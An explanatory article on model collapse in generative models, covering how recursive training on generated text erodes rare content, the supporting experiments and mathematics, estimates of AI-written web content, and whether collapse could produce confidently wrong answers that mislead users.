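# Model collapse and misleading AI answers: whether training on generated data raises confident errors, and how to measure it

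## Model collapse and the argument that it misleads users

Model collapse is the progressive degradation of a generative model trained on the output of earlier models. A generative model learns from examples of text, images or sound and produces more of the same kind; widely used chatbots run on such models. The idea reached a wide audience in July 2024, when the journal *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They reported that indiscriminate training on generated material makes the rare parts of the original data disappear.

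Much of the discussion since then has been about whether future models will be duller or less capable. A narrower safety worry is that a collapsed model might lose factual accuracy while still writing fluently and confidently, and people who rely on it would then act on false answers without suspecting they were wrong.

### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

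$$p(x) = p(x_1)\cdot p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdot p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the passages in the training set get high probability. After the words "the patient has a fractured", a model trained on hospital notes might give "wrist" a probability of 0.3, "hip" 0.2, and "hyoid", a small bone in the throat, 0.0001. (The figures are invented.)

The software writes by drawing one token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Two common settings alter the draw. *Temperature* rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A value below 1 makes the likely tokens even more likely, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.95, a token with a probability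 of 0.96 is the only one kept, so it is always chosen. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that this happened at 73% of steps when a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered trivia questions. Generated text can therefore contain fewer unlikely words than the model's own probabilities would produce.

Those unlikely words belong to the *tail*, the rare but real part of a data distribution, which includes uncommon diseases, obscure facts and unusual phrasings. Averages can hide what happens there. In *Position*, a critical review of the field, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's expected error over all real data from its expected error on tail events alone, and note that the second can worsen while the first stays the same. For example, if rare cases make up 1% of a test and a model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to zero, its overall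 score drops by 0.8 percentage points, which most people would attribute to noise.

Two measures come up constantly in this literature. *Perplexity* is how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did about as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens at every step. OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues used, had a perplexity of 115 on a collection of Wikipedia articles before it trained on such articles, and 34 afterwards. The number means little until one knows whose text the model was predicting, because a model can predict its own output very well and human writing very badly.

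*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, and computing it requires no outside text. The formula is $H = -\sum p \log p$, summed over the possible next tokens. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and complete certainty gives zero. A model ought to concentrate its probability on one word after "the capital of France is", so low entropy is not a fault in itself. It becomes a fault on questions where the model is often wrong.

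### Training on generated text

*Synthetic data* is training data produced by a model rather than written by people or recorded by instruments. Sumit and colleagues point out that it gets into training sets in two ways. Some developers add it on purpose, for instance by training a model further on its own answers, which may improve the model and saves paying people to label examples. Anyone who trains on recent web pages also takes in generated text by accident.

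In *recursive training*, each model trains on data its predecessor generated, then generates the training data for its successor. Each round is a *generation*, and generation 0 is the starting model.

The risk of model collapse depends a good deal on what happens to the older data. Under *replacement*, each generation's synthetic data takes the place of all earlier data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this "fully synthetic" training, as opposed to "partially synthetic" training, which mixes the previous model's output with original data. Under *accumulation*, the training set grows at every step and keeps the original human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes accumulation as one of the proposed safeguards.

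In an example that starts with 1,000 human documents, each model generates 1,000 more. Under replacement, the first model trained on generated text has no human documents in its training set. Under accumulation, the set holds 5,000 documents after four rounds, of which 1,000 (20%) are human. That share approaches zero with further rounds, even though all the human documents are kept.

Blends are possible too. Shumailov and colleagues treat the next training set as a weighted mixture of three sources. In simplified notation:

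$$q_{\text{next}} = a\,m + b\,q + c\,h$$

Here m is the newest model's output, q is the data the previous generation used, h is the original data, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Their mathematical results set b and c to zero, so the newest model's output completely replaces the earlier data.

### What counts as model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set, and the resulting models "mis-perceive reality". In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the data distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. Other researchers use the same name but measure different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, and Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues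 also complain in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that measures vary. Readers of a report that a model "collapsed" therefore need to check what the study measured.

Three other problems produce similar symptoms.

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a model, whether or not the model was trained on generated data. The US standards institute NIST calls this confabulation, which *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes as generating and confidently presenting false content. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of one model's X-ray reports referred to earlier reports that the model had never seen. The model had learned to do this from reports by radiologists, who often cite a patient's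 earlier scans.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an old skill when training on a new task overwrites it. Purely human data can cause it too, so researchers have to design experiments that separate it from model collapse. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) restarted every generation from the same original model, so that cumulative damage from repeated retraining could not explain their results.

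*Post-training narrowing* is a loss of variety caused by instruction tuning and preference training, the stages in which developers teach a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. It can happen within a single generation. Many researchers call it mode collapse, which is confusing because some also use that phrase for one of the eight definitions above.

### The argument in five premises

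The safety argument is scattered across several works. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, describe a process in three stages in which factual accuracy deteriorates while surface fluency persists, and the outputs become "confidently wrong". He and colleagues make a similar case for medical records and add that routine monitoring would miss the damage. Sumit and colleagues observe that confidence is what users act on, so a model that grows surer of its mistakes has become worse even if it makes no more of them. Put together, the argument has five premises:

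1. Developers train the models in use on growing amounts of model output, under conditions that cause collapse.
2. Such training removes rare content and makes outputs uniform.
3. The loss produces false answers, not only bland ones.
4. The false answers keep their confidence or gain more.
5. Users and ordinary monitoring do not notice.

If all five hold, collapse misleads the people who rely on these models, and the error persists because nobody is looking for it.

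The argument's premises are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one seldom supports another. One premise is that developers train under the conditions that cause collapse. This depends on company practice, and researchers disagree about what those conditions are. Xie and Hu write that a small proportion of synthetic data can be enough. Schaeffer and colleagues reply to such claims that the best-known failures come from experiments that delete all earlier data after each round, which does not happen on the internet. Another premise, that rare content disappears, is statistical, and researchers can study it on a small computer.

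Losing content does not necessarily make a model give false answers. A model that has lost information about the hyoid bone might give a vaguer but true answer, such as "an injury to the neck", or it might wrongly name a more commonly mentioned bone. The outcome probably depends on how specific an answer the question demands and whether training rewarded the model for expressing uncertainty. A measured loss of variety does not show which kind of answer the model will give.

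Researchers measure a model's confidence from its probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, from a percentage the model states, or from the wording of the answer. These measures don't necessarily move together, and confidence doesn't have to follow accuracy. Sumit and colleagues ran a training loop in which the model's confidence rose over five rounds while its accuracy barely changed, so answers can become more confident without a large loss of facts. A model could also lose facts and become less confident, in which case its calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) might remain fairly good.

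### One missing finding, followed through

A chest X-ray example shows how the premises connect. He et al. trained language models on real radiology reports, then trained each later generation only on the previous generation's reports. By generation 4, nodules (small round spots on the image), masses and fractures had vanished from the sample of generated reports they examined, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. These models produced text with no image input. Suppose that a rare lung disease first appears as a nodule, and that a hospital drafts reports from X-rays with software trained on records that have lost these findings.

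Suppose a patient arrives with lung disease and the software drafts "no acute findings", as it does, usually correctly, for nearly everyone. The report is wrong, but it reads exactly like a healthy person's, so the doctor sends the patient home. The report goes into the record, and the next model trains on one more diseased lung described as normal. The hospital's check doesn't catch the problem because it compares new reports with recent ones, and those match closely. He and colleagues warn that a model can improve on test data that resembles its training set while getting worse at handling real clinical text.

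Every link in that story can break.

The developer might have kept the radiologists' old reports, including their mentions of nodules, in the training set. The 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models* calls anchoring the data in human material the standard remedy. It is plausible that generated text is entering medical records, since 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical workflows, according to a figure cited by He and colleagues. We can't tell from that figure whether any developer trains on those records alone.

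Retraining might instead have removed only some turns of phrase. The reports would then all follow one template and be tedious to read, but they would still mention the nodule. Or the software might have lost the word "nodule" and write "shadow in the upper right lung, cause unclear" instead. That report would be worse than a radiologist's but still true, and the doctor would order a scan.

The program might also write the false sentence with low confidence. If it showed its low confidence on the screen, or sent doubtful cases to a radiologist, the patient would get a second look. This works only if the confidence signal is informative and the hospital acts on it, and neither is guaranteed.

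Finally, the hospital might audit the system differently, by having radiologists re-read X-rays chosen to include rare findings. The radiologists would then find the nodules the system had missed, and the hospital could go back to an older version of the software before many patients were harmed.

If any one of the five premises fails, the conclusion does not follow, so the argument as a whole is less likely to hold than its separate premises suggest. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%.

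The software can still be unsafe if a step in this argument fails. The patient with the nodule could get the same false report from a model trained on no generated text, because models can hallucinate or read X-rays poorly for other reasons. In that case collapse is not to blame, so we cannot assume that better training data would fix the problem.

The answer may also differ between systems. A clinic that retrains a small model every year on its own recent records comes much closer to replacing its older training data than a large laboratory does. This is because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, the leading laboratories have already collected human text from before generated writing became common.

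## How training on generated text removes rare content

The claim that recursive training removes rare content is the best supported of the five premises, because in the simplest case chance alone causes the loss. Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

The main source of error is finite sampling. A model generates a limited number of examples for its successor, and these leave some content out. This error would disappear if every training set were infinite.

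Another source of error is limited capacity, which means the model is too simple for the data. If someone fits a single bell curve to data that form two separate humps, the curve peaks in the gap between them, where there were hardly any data. Collecting more data would not fix this. On its own, though, this error occurs only in the first model, because the next one is fitted to data from a single bell curve, which it can match perfectly.

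The remaining source of error is imperfect optimisation. Even with unlimited data and capacity, the training procedure can fail to find the best available model, for instance because it favours some kinds of solution over others. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) listed only sampling and capacity in *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint of the *Nature* article.

These errors can partly cancel. A more flexible model can fit the real pattern more closely, but it can also fit random noise in its training sample, and the next model then trains on that noise.

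### Losing an item by chance

Sampling error is easiest to follow in a model that only counts. The probability it gives an item is that item's share of the training samples, and the item could be a word, a diagnosis or a whole sentence. If an item has a probability of 1% and the model generates 100 samples, each sample misses it with probability 0.99. All of them miss it with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

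If a rare item is missing from the generated text, the next model counts zero occurrences and gives it a probability of zero. That model never generates the item, so no later model can recover it.

The item's expected share stays at exactly 1%, because runs in which it turns up two or three times offset those in which it disappears. Its share can rise or fall from round to round, but once it reaches zero, the item can't return. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop runs long enough, every sample ends up identical, and the chance that a given item is the one left equals its original probability. The 1% item therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

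We can also calculate how quickly variety as a whole declines. Let V be the probability that two random draws from the model differ:

$$V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Drawing twice from the next model amounts to picking two of its n training samples, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same sample, so the two items are the same. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous model, which differ with probability V. So the expected value shrinks by a fixed factor per generation:

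$$E[V_{k+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) V_k$$

With n = 100, expected variety halves in about 69 generations.

Tracking only V can miss early collapse, because V can barely change while many items disappear. If a model has 100 items at 1% each, each item has about a 37% chance of being lost in one round of 100 samples. About 37 items are therefore gone after the first round, which is early collapse, but the expected value of V has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.98. Late collapse, in which one item crowds out the rest, takes far longer.

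### The same loss in a bell curve

Measurements such as height or blood pressure are continuous, so counting identical items doesn't work. The standard textbook model for them is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (its spread). Recursive training here means fitting a Gaussian to n samples, drawing n new samples from the fitted curve, and repeating with the new samples.

The curve is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. On average, the fitted variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the distribution the samples came from. This equals the earlier factor of 1 − 1/n, so with n = 100 the expected variance also halves in about 69 generations.

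Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise and a fall of equal percentage don't cancel. For example, a variance of 1 becomes 0.75 after a 50% rise and a 50% fall. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

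The mean also drifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 runs that started from the same curve, with 100 samples per generation. The spread tended to zero in every run, and the means settled at different values. A collapsed Gaussian therefore gives nearly the same value every time, and that value can be far from the original mean.

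*The Curse of Recursion* includes a two-dimensional version with two clusters of points and 1,000 samples per generation. The fit was close at the start and visibly distorted by generation 50. By generation 2,000, it had shrunk almost to a point.

### Why neural networks depart from the counting model

A language model gives some probability even to words that never appeared in that position in its training data. If a hospital trains a model on notes that never mention a hyoid fracture, the model may still give "hyoid" a small probability, perhaps because the word appeared in its earlier training on general text. The word can then reappear in a later generation of the model, which is impossible in the counting model. Shumailov and colleagues therefore say that complete collapse "may or may not occur" in practice.

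A network that gives some probability to real things missing from its training data will also give some to things that do not exist, and the next model trains on its output, which can include both.

Sampling settings can also cancel the benefit. Xie and Hu warn that a low temperature or a very small top-p prunes rare events from the next training set. The model never writes a word that top-p discards, so generating more text doesn't reduce this loss.

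Outside data has the opposite effect. Live Science describes theoretical work on simple distributions, such as bell curves and coin flips, in which adding a single human-made data point to the synthetic pool prevented collapse. The counting model suggests a reason. If every training set contains one item from outside, the samples can never all become copies of some other item. But one data point can hardly preserve thousands of rare facts, so such a result is much more relevant to late collapse than to early collapse.

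### The 2024 experiment

In the *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation of the model on it. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole sequence five times.

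The model generated its continuations with beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial texts at each step and returns the best complete one. This method excludes unlikely wording from the synthetic data by design, so the experiment does not cleanly test the sampling theory above. The setup was lenient in another respect, because the prompts in every generation came from the original human text.

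There were two versions, one with no original data after the start and one that mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives the perplexities on real Wikipedia text:

| Model | No original data kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Generation 9 | 53 | 37 |

Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of 20 to 28 points without original data, slightly more than these figures imply. Most of that loss disappeared when a tenth of the human text was kept, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because those models also made ten passes through their training data instead of five.

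Even the worse result, a perplexity of 53, is well short of total collapse. The model's perplexity was 115 before any training on Wikipedia articles, so it kept most of the improvement from that training. *The Curse of Recursion* describes the fine-tuned models as showing only early signs of collapse.

Much of the generated text repeated itself, a common fault in small language models whatever they train on. To check whether repetition caused the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated words. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, because the penalty pushed the models into less suitable wording and later models learned from it. Repetition therefore can't be the only cause, but the rerun doesn't show how much it contributed to the original result, since the penalty itself made the models worse.

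### From lost variety to false statements

Losing rare content does not necessarily produce false statements, but a second finding from the same experiment suggests that training on generated text might. Shumailov and colleagues used the generation 0 model, which had trained on real articles, to score text from later generations. Most of that text became more predictable, as expected if rare content were disappearing. But a small part became much less predictable, and included sequences introduced by the later models that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

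In the published sample, the prompt was a passage about who designed English parish church towers. The generation 5 model continued it with a long list of languages. The generation 9 model produced text about jackrabbits, listing black-tailed and white-tailed ones, which exist, and blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed ones, which do not.

*The Curse of Recursion* reports something similar for pictures. The researchers trained a small image model on handwritten digits and then on its own output for 20 generations, without any original data. The final images were less varied and looked like a blend of all the digits rather than any actual digit. Yet the original model's encoder, which summarises an image as a few numbers, placed later images closer and closer to the centre of its range, where the most typical images belong. Using an old model to evaluate a new one's output is therefore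 not always reliable.

This evidence only loosely links lost variety to falsehood. A sentence can have high perplexity and still be true. The continuation from generation 0 also contained an error, describing an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century, so recursion didn't introduce false statements into this model. Few readers would notice the church error, which makes it more likely to mislead users than the jackrabbits, which almost anyone would notice.

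### How fast it happens

Suresh and colleagues worked out how long rare items last in the counting model. If an item occurs λ times in the original data, and is a small part of it, the chance that it has gone after k rounds is approximately

$$e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

where g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k. For an item that occurs once, this gives 37% after one round, 73% after five and 84% after ten. An item that occurs 100 times is practically certain to survive ten rounds and has about a 14% chance of disappearing within a hundred. The time to lose a word is thus roughly proportional to how often it occurred. Suresh and colleagues checked their predictions on simple word-sequence models of WikiText-2, generating a million tokens per round, and found a close match.

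The conclusion that collapse could be very slow in practice seems right for late collapse. With a million samples per round, variety in the counting model takes about 693,000 rounds to halve. But a larger dataset doesn't protect a fact that appears in only one document, which has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round whether the dataset has a hundred documents or a million.

The size of the training set could also change from round to round. *The Curse of Recursion* estimates that the expected squared distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows roughly as

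$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} + \cdots\right)$$

where σ² is the original variance and each n is the number of samples in one round. With a constant n the sum grows without limit. It stays finite only if the samples increase faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, for example with its square.

### When every generation reuses the same random numbers

Experiments have often found repeated phrases within ten generations, much sooner than these formulas suggest. Beam search and truncated sampling can explain part of the gap. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) identifies another cause in the software that generates the text.

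Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so others can reproduce their results. Liu and Han used vLLM, a program for running language models. At each position in the text, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and writes the token with the highest result. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position.

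A token with probability p and random number x then wins, on average over its competitors' numbers, with probability

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Suppose a token has probability p = 10% and the seed assigns it an unusually low number, x = 0.05. The token then appears at that position in about 64% of texts generated with that seed. Averaged over all possible values of x, the chance is exactly 10%, so a test on single texts would not detect a problem. But the next model trains on a batch in which the token is far too common. If training raises the token's probability to 30% and the same seed is reused, the token appears 89% of the time.

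To test this, Liu and Han had small open models continue the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of its predecessor's texts. They varied whether the texts in a batch shared a seed and whether the seeds came back in the next generation, and measured the fraction of unique four-word sequences, which is 1 when nothing repeats. These are the values at generation 0 and generation 3:

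| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the batch, same every generation | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Shared by the batch, new every generation | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate for each text, same every generation | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Separate for each text, new every generation | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The fast loss occurred only when all texts shared a seed and that seed was reused across generations. Seven models from five families lost variety quickly under these conditions but kept it when each text had its own seed. The damage persisted even after the shared seed was removed. When Liu and Han sampled from the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model with a separate seed for each text, 46% of the samples still began with the phrase that had previously filled all of them.

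It is unknown how much of the earlier literature this practice affects. It can't explain the *Nature* result, because ordinary beam search draws no random numbers. Liu and Han found signs of the practice in the data that Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues released with *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), where three quarters of the texts in one round occurred 54 to 60 times each. They do not claim this overturns the paper's conclusions. Their own tests covered models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one run per condition, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7 in the two models they checked.

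Giving each text its own seed did not stop all degradation. Five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, measured with a separate model (GPT-2-large), had risen by roughly 33% to 100%. This fits the gradual build-up of error that the theory predicts. The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B, for example, produced jumbled words by generation 2 and strings of brackets and punctuation by generation 3. Its score for unique four-word sequences stayed close to 1 throughout because each sample was different nonsense.

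## Whether models in use are trained under the conditions that cause collapse

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what each model trained on. The first premise of the safety argument is that developers train real systems under similar conditions. Their training sets would have to contain growing amounts of generated text, and they would have to combine it with older data in a way that lets errors build up. There is good evidence that exposure to generated text is growing, but the leading developers probably don't meet the conditions for severe collapse.

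### How much of the web is generated

Language models learn largely from web pages, so how much generated text they train on depends partly on how many of those pages AI wrote. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many of the other pages predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, the share was 35%.

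Other counts seem to disagree. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. Two marketing companies have also published figures: Ahrefs in Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, and Graphite in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Most of the disagreement comes from what they sampled and what they counted:

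| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages of any age, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages from after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, first half of 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, first quarter of 2026 | Mainly AI | 49.9% |
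| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |

A developer who trains on a whole web snapshot therefore takes in a much smaller share of generated text than one who collects only recent pages. Both shares are well below the 90% of online content that Europol, the EU's police agency, once forecast AI would generate by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The AI share of the whole web can still rise, because new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

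All these figures depend on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pew Research Center reports that its detector flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT's release, and most of those were probably false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true share in July 2026 was about 9%, not 10%. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

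Graphite tested three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI-written. On articles written by three recent models, the detectors missed 2% or less on average. Graphite did not test articles that a person had rewritten from an AI draft. Dolezal and colleagues also tested their detector before using it and found no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but they had only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths.

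Law gives no error rate for the Ahrefs detector, so the 74% figure is hard to interpret. Counting a page as partly AI if it contains any detected AI text makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written passages, and its errors are independent, it would count about 18% of human-written pages with ten passages as partly AI.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were. They also asked 50 people to fact-check claims taken from the sites. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, although a small effect could easily go undetected in 33 months of data. Future models may therefore train on somewhat more uniform text, but this study gives no evidence that the text is less accurate.

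### From the web to the training set

A web page affects a model only if a developer trains on it. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) review published model descriptions and note that developers stopped giving specific lists of their training data after 2023, so we don't know how much generated text the current leading models have trained on.

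The older descriptions suggest that developers usually keep old data and add to it. Vu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama, GPT and Phi, three well-documented families of models. Developers also include some generated text on purpose. The Phi models, for example, were trained partly on synthetic "textbook" material.

Training sets have grown too. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This growth makes it unlikely that Meta replaced all the earlier text, though it doesn't prove that Meta kept all of it. Developers can also choose sources with less AI text. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

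### What happens when developers keep the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues directly compared replacement with accumulation. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size for its successor, which they trained from scratch.

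Replacement made the models steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, while with accumulation they stayed as good or improved slightly. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures tested.

We can see why in a simpler case. Suppose each "model" only estimates average blood pressure from a batch of measurements, then generates a new batch centred on its estimate. Let E be the expected squared error of the original estimate. Under replacement, each round adds another random error of the same size, so the total after n rounds is nE. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data in round n. Its random error therefore moves the overall average by only 1/n as much, and adds only 1/n² as much squared error:

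$$E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

The error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, even though the share of real measurements approaches zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error also stays bounded in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of statistical models.

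Accumulation gives later models more data as well as keeping the old data, so either could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by training models on purely synthetic sets that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The blood-pressure example shows the same pattern, with errors given as multiples of E:

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
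|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Generating more text does not make up for discarding the original text unless the amount generated grows very quickly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that this amount must grow even faster if each model's estimates are biased.

The language experiment has two limitations. Its "original" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it didn't test whether human writing survives. The stories were also at kindergarten level and probably contained few rare facts to lose.

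In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the damage, but the error still rose. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. This looks like early collapse, and it happened even though every original photograph was still in the training set.

Keeping a document in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learns much from it. Suppose one in 10,000 human-written records mentions a rare disease, and generated records never mention it because the models' sampling settings exclude unlikely words. After nine additions of generated records, each as large as the original set, only one record in 100,000 mentions the disease, even though all the original records are still there.

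### When the training budget is fixed

Developers may keep all their old data but lack the computing power to train on it every time. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Collapse or Thrive*. They let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each new model on a subset of fixed size. The models got worse gradually, without the explosive decline that replacing old data with synthetic data can cause.

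For example, a developer might start with 1,000 human documents, add 1,000 generated ones each round, and be able to train on only 1,000 at a time. Once there are 10,000 documents, a random selection of 1,000 contains about 100 of the human ones. A fact that appears in only one human document has a 90% chance of being left out, unless a generated document repeats it. The developer could avoid much of this loss by selecting human documents more often, if it can still identify them.

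Vu and colleagues think this fixed-budget case is the most realistic because computing power is limited. But the leading developers' budgets have been growing, as the Llama figures show, so their situation is probably between full accumulation and a fixed budget. We don't know how much weight these developers give to older human text.

### How small a share of synthetic data does harm

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse, even if only a tiny share of the training set is synthetic. This seems to contradict the accumulation results.

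Their theorem is about linear regression with d inputs and n training examples. A fraction p of the examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. When there are many examples per input, the expected error on real data is approximately

$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where σ² is the amount of random noise in the data and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. Adding more data shrinks the error from noise, but p²c² stays the same as long as p and c do. The model therefore stops improving at some point, however much data the developer adds.

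Papers disagree about the smallest harmful share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes a figure of 1% to this line of work, whereas the published version of *Strong Model Collapse* gives 1 in 1,000. Neither number is a threshold in the theorem, because any fixed share above zero has some effect. But the effect depends on the square of the share, so it can be very small. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the formula gives:

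| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Examples per input before it equals the error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

A share of 0.1% therefore only matters to someone who has an enormous amount of data and needs extremely accurate predictions.

The theorem also assumes that the error in the synthetic data stays the same as the training set grows. In practice, a better generator would make c² smaller, and a developer might remove some of the worst examples. Dohmatob and colleagues extend the mathematics to simplified neural networks, but not to language models as developers train them.

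They tested GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on training data that was between 0.1% and 100% synthetic. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes from more training data. They expect improvement to eventually plateau or become very slow, but they infer this from their theory.

The results on accumulation and strong collapse are compatible. After 100 rounds of accumulation in the blood-pressure example, the dataset is 100 times as large as the original, but the error is 1.63E. With 100 times as many real measurements, the error would have been 0.01E. This model has avoided collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it, because its error stays bounded, but it also fits what Dohmatob and colleagues call collapse, because the extra data didn't reduce its error.

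For a developer, this means that unlabelled generated text can waste much of the benefit of a larger dataset without making the model worse than its predecessor. This is a real problem, but much less severe than collapse.

### Why one human data point isn't enough

The theoretical work that Live Science described, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, seems much more optimistic, because a single human data point was enough to prevent collapse in simple models. But one data point is too little to preserve thousands of rare facts. Choosing a new human document at random in each round wouldn't help much, because a fact that appears in one document per million would turn up about once in a million rounds. The result does show that findings from purely synthetic loops may not carry over to loops with even a little outside information. Developers can't use it to work out how much human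 text they need, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* concludes from a simple model of language that they must choose the amount of synthetic text carefully even when they keep real data.

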